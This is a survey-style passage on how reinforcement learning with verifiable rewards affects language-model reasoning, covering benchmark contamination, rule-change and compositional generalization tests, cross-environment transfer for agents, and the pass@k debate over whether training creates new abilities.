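A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of its learning happens in pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token throughout a vast collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, so the policy already has many skills when its first episode begins. This makes it hard to find test instances that are new to the model and to tell what reinforcement learning has added.

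### Rewards from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual set-up. The model receives a prompt x and writes a response y, which normally contains some working and a final answer. A verifier then gives a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For programming problems, the verifier runs the model's code on a set of tests. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise

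J(θ) = E_{x ~ D} E_{y ~ π_θ(·|x)} [r(x, y)],

where D is the distribution of prompts. J is the expected success rate with one attempt per problem.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the responses are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight responses per prompt, this happens about 99.2% of the time on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

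Each problem is an instance. Its context is the prompt and whatever the verifier uses, such as the correct answer, which the model doesn't see. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. For a model that uses tools, some actions are search queries or clicks, and the environment's responses also become part of the state.

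A task family might be all the problems that one generator can produce, or all problems from mathematics contests. A generator has parameters, such as the number of digits, so a researcher can test inside or outside the range used in training. Contest problems don't come with such parameters, so it isn't obvious how to tell whether a new one tests interpolation or extrapolation.

### What pretraining may already contain

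An agent in Procgen's easy mode trains only on 200 levels. A language model trains on its reinforcement learning prompts, which researchers can list, and on its pretraining data, which most developers don't publish. A problem missing from the prompts may still be in the pretraining data along with its answer, which researchers call contamination.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigates why some researchers had found that language models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were random or wrong. This happened mainly with Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on well-known benchmarks such as MATH-500 and AIME, a US mathematics contest, and seldom with other models, such as Llama. The paper traces the pattern to contamination of Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had what it needed to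 solve the additional problems it got right after training.

Removing exact copies of test problems from the training data is not enough to keep the two separate, because reworded versions can remain. Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the Olmo models and found reworded duplicates of 76% of the test problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP, two programming benchmarks. Fine-tuning a model on duplicates of some test problems also raised its accuracy on the benchmark's other problems, by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination. These gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Accuracy on the held-out half of a benchmark can therefore overstate how well a model generalises.

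Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned models on problems that differed in content from the test problems but had embeddings close to theirs. This produced no such gain, so a small distance between embeddings did not identify the training problems that would help.

### New rules and new surroundings

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by changing the rules of a task between training and testing. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did this with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use words like "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

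Two further tests changed what the model saw. One trained it on pictures of black cards and tested it on red ones, and the other trained it on routes in New York and tested it in other cities. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers. Both methods started from the same model, which had 11 billion weights, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows percentage scores on the changed tasks.

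| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as pictures, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from pictures, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as pictures, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation from pictures, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

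Reinforcement learning raised all six scores, and fine-tuning lowered them all. In the test with new direction words, the score is the share of correct steps, not of completed routes. The fine-tuned model fell from 80.8% to 1.3% on this test. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the fall, since "left" and "right" are common words. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model to use compass directions regardless of the prompt.

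The paper's title is broader than its results. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed on about 85% of hands with the new card values. Much of its improvement depended on retrying after feedback from the verifier. Its score on the new rule rose by 5.99 points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one. Reinforcement learning failed altogether without some fine-tuning first, because the original model's rambling responses earned no usable rewards. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that had been fine-tuned too much.

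### Harder problems and new combinations

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 generators of mathematics problems, each with adjustable complexity, and used them to build three kinds of test:

- Exploratory tests use harder problems of the same type. A model that has counted rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. After finding common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
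- Transformative tests look like the training problems but need another method. A model that has learned to solve equations by trying out fractions might meet x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, where this fails. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1,000 problems for each setting. Exploratory results varied by subject. In logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels of complexity and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on a wider range of levels did not always help. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% whether the model had trained on levels 1 and 2 or on levels 1 to 4.

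Compositional gains were usually small, even when the model had improved greatly on both separate skills. Accuracy on transformative tests mostly stayed near zero. In the matrix-rank task, training raised accuracy by 56 points on ordinary problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a different method. Sun and colleagues also found that the accuracy of leading models from early 2025 fell to near zero at the highest complexity, but those models are now far out of date.

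Experiments in 2026 reproduced parts of this pattern and suggested some causes. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks about data structures, such as lists and trees. Training on separate skills did not reliably help with tasks that combined them, but training on the combined tasks transferred more readily to the separate skills.

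A model may also fail on harder problems because it reaches a token limit. *Learning from Less* (2026) trained models on easy problems about graphs (networks of linked points). Performance fell sharply on medium problems and further on hard ones, partly because long problems exceeded the limit more often.

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) found a failure that neither missing skills nor lack of room fully explains. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function f and an output y, and asked for several strings of digits x with f(x) = y. For example, if f replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, both 27 and 72 give 22. They trained the model on 18 functions, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits and two solutions per problem.

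The model then solved about 90% of problems with six new functions of the same kind. Its accuracy stayed above 80% when it was asked for three to six solutions, but fell to 6% with functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length. On the familiar kind of problem, the model worked backwards through the function in 85% of its responses. On the three hardest test sets, it did so in fewer than half of its responses, and in the rest it guessed whole strings one after another, often until it reached the token limit.

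Pang and Wang largely restored the better method, working backwards, by replacing half the training problems with ones that have a single solution. The model then worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder tests and was much more accurate on them, although its accuracy on the original kind of problem hardly changed. The new training problems were less like the tests, which all asked for several solutions, so choosing the training problems closest to the tests would have led to a worse policy.

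### Transfer between domains

Researchers can also use generated problems to train a model in one subject and test it in another. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide more than 100 problem generators in areas such as algebra, logic and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one area at a time. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised its score in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on algebra lowered its score on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

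Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a short training run mainly taught a model to put its answers in the required format, which could help in any subject. Contamination may also explain some of the gains. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the same contrast between the two families to contamination. Later suites cover other kinds of input. *TRON* (2026), for example, has 520 generated visual environments.

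*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that most open research on LLM agents trains on one domain and reports gains in that same domain. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, instead trained agents in each of five text environments and tested them in all five. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

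| Training environment | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft, crafting objects in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Transfer to harder tasks within the same environment was strong. An agent that trained only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Average gains across environments were small and depended on which environment the agent trained on. Training on WebShop raised the BabyAI score by 12 points, but training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score by 18. A symmetric measure of distance between the two environments could not predict both results. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge and in what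 the agent can observe and do. Training on several environments, together or in sequence, gave better results overall.

Transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks is also stronger in one direction. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained on chat prompts, with a second network scoring their responses, improved at mathematics nearly as much as models trained on mathematics with a verifier. Training with a verifier brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts were used.

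### Does training create new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

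Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rose from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 fell from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many open models. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models, which had not yet had reinforcement learning, overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at k = 128. The researchers ruled out lucky guesses as the explanation by reading the base model's correct responses to 25 problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of those problems, at least one response had valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more often find solutions it could already produce,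 but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Imitating a stronger model's responses, by contrast, widened that range.

Several results from 2026 support this view. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They had the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. Changing 4% of tokens isn't trivial, though, because a few choices can redirect a whole solution.

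*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their base models and split each change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing means reaching an answer before the token limit, and reliability means being right once finished. Reach covers gains on problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus losses on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. If a base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 80% of those right, it scores 48%. If training raises only the finishing rate, to 90%, the score rises to 72% without any improvement in reasoning.

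At tight token limits, finishing more responses accounted for 82% of the change. Where the base model already finished nearly all its responses, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that the base models had not, but only 3.5% of those successes held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. All 20 trained models started from base models that had already learned to reason at length, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

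The main evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model new abilities comes from artificial tasks where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of string functions one at a time. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then enabled it to handle unseen combinations, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task whose separate steps the model already knew. In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues add that training on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that new skills don't show up in pass@k when the base model already does well on the benchmark.

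*Select and Improve* (2026) disputes part of this. In its experiments with arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning extended chains of two steps to longer ones only if the model had seen some chains in earlier fine-tuning. Without them, the model did not improve, although it knew each separate step. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems.

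In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch on known data. The data consisted of rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the hardest problems one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

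The model trained with reinforcement learning combined rules into valid shortcuts that had never appeared as single steps in pretraining, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". A model that only imitated its own successful attempts found fewer valid shortcuts and many more invalid ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits.

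This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that pretraining did not contain. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and with more tokens the base model might have solved some of them step by step. Part of the gain could then count as finishing, in Yang's terms. The two studies are compatible because a model can learn a new, shorter method for problems it could already solve at greater length.

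Evidence from agents is less conclusive. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent that did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. *KARL* interprets this as a new capability, but sixteen attempts may be too few to show that, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the trained models.

Failed attempts cannot prove that an ability is absent, since even 1,024 failures on a problem are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests as a compromise that training mostly sharpens what a model already does well but may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers some support for this. Training on hard problems raised pass@k but barely improved pass@1, while training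 on easy problems lowered pass@k. With prolonged training on hard problems, the model also began to forget easy ones.

Both sides agree that training usually raises pass@1, the expected return that earlier sections used to judge a policy. A user who can make only one attempt benefits from reliability, whether or not the ability is new. Most of the before-and-after comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion weights, because they require access to the model before reinforcement learning. It is uncertain how far their results apply to the strongest current models, which are much more capable and have had far more training.

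### Finding problems that are new to the model

Generating fresh problems is the simplest way to avoid contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses a generator of arithmetic problems of any length, so a long enough problem almost certainly has no copy in the training data. Short problems give less protection. Four cards with values from 1 to 13 can form only 1,820 combinations, and solutions to the 24 game are easy to find online. Even when a problem is new, the model may have practised on thousands from the same template. Generating fresh problems can therefore rule out recall of the answer, but it doesn't show how far a problem is from familiar ones. Researchers can use the generator's parameters to measure that distance only from the training problems they know about.

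Changing a rule protects against memorised answers if it also changes the correct answer. In the card game, this means leaving out hands without a jack, queen or king, which make up about a third of random deals. A model that keeps giving the old answer has relied on the old rule. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have seen the new rule before. Many card games count jacks, queens and kings as 11, 12 and 13, so Chu and colleagues' test rule was new in reinforcement learning but probably not in pretraining.

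A third approach uses problems published after the model's training data were collected. Yue and colleagues tested programming models on 279 problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and Yang used 276 recent contest problems, some of them newer than every model in the study. A date cut-off rules out copies of the published problem if the developer's stated date is correct and applies to every stage of training. The training data may still contain an older problem with the same content, and Spiesberger and colleagues found such duplicates to be common. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of AIME problems from their reinforcement learning data, but they could not remove them from Qwen's pretraining data.

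Recent problems are also scarce. AIME supplies only 30 a year, so if a model's true success rate were 80%, its score on one year's problems would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Once those problems are online, later models may train on them.

Testing a model on problems that nobody had solved when it was trained gives the strongest protection against copying. If a problem was really open, the training data cannot have contained its solution. The answer still has to be checkable, for example by a program that verifies each step of a proof or tests whether a proposed object has the required properties. A correct solution must be new, but it may still be close to what the model had learned, because the training data may have contained partial results or a method from another field that needed only a small change. A problem may also have stayed open because few people had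 tried it.

A single solved problem also doesn't give a success rate. If a model attempts 500 open problems and solves five, its success rate is 1%, but a report of only the five successes wouldn't show this. Researchers would need to fix the list of problems in advance and publish the failures too. Even then, the rate would apply to problems like those on the list, and researchers have no accepted measure of how similar another open problem is.
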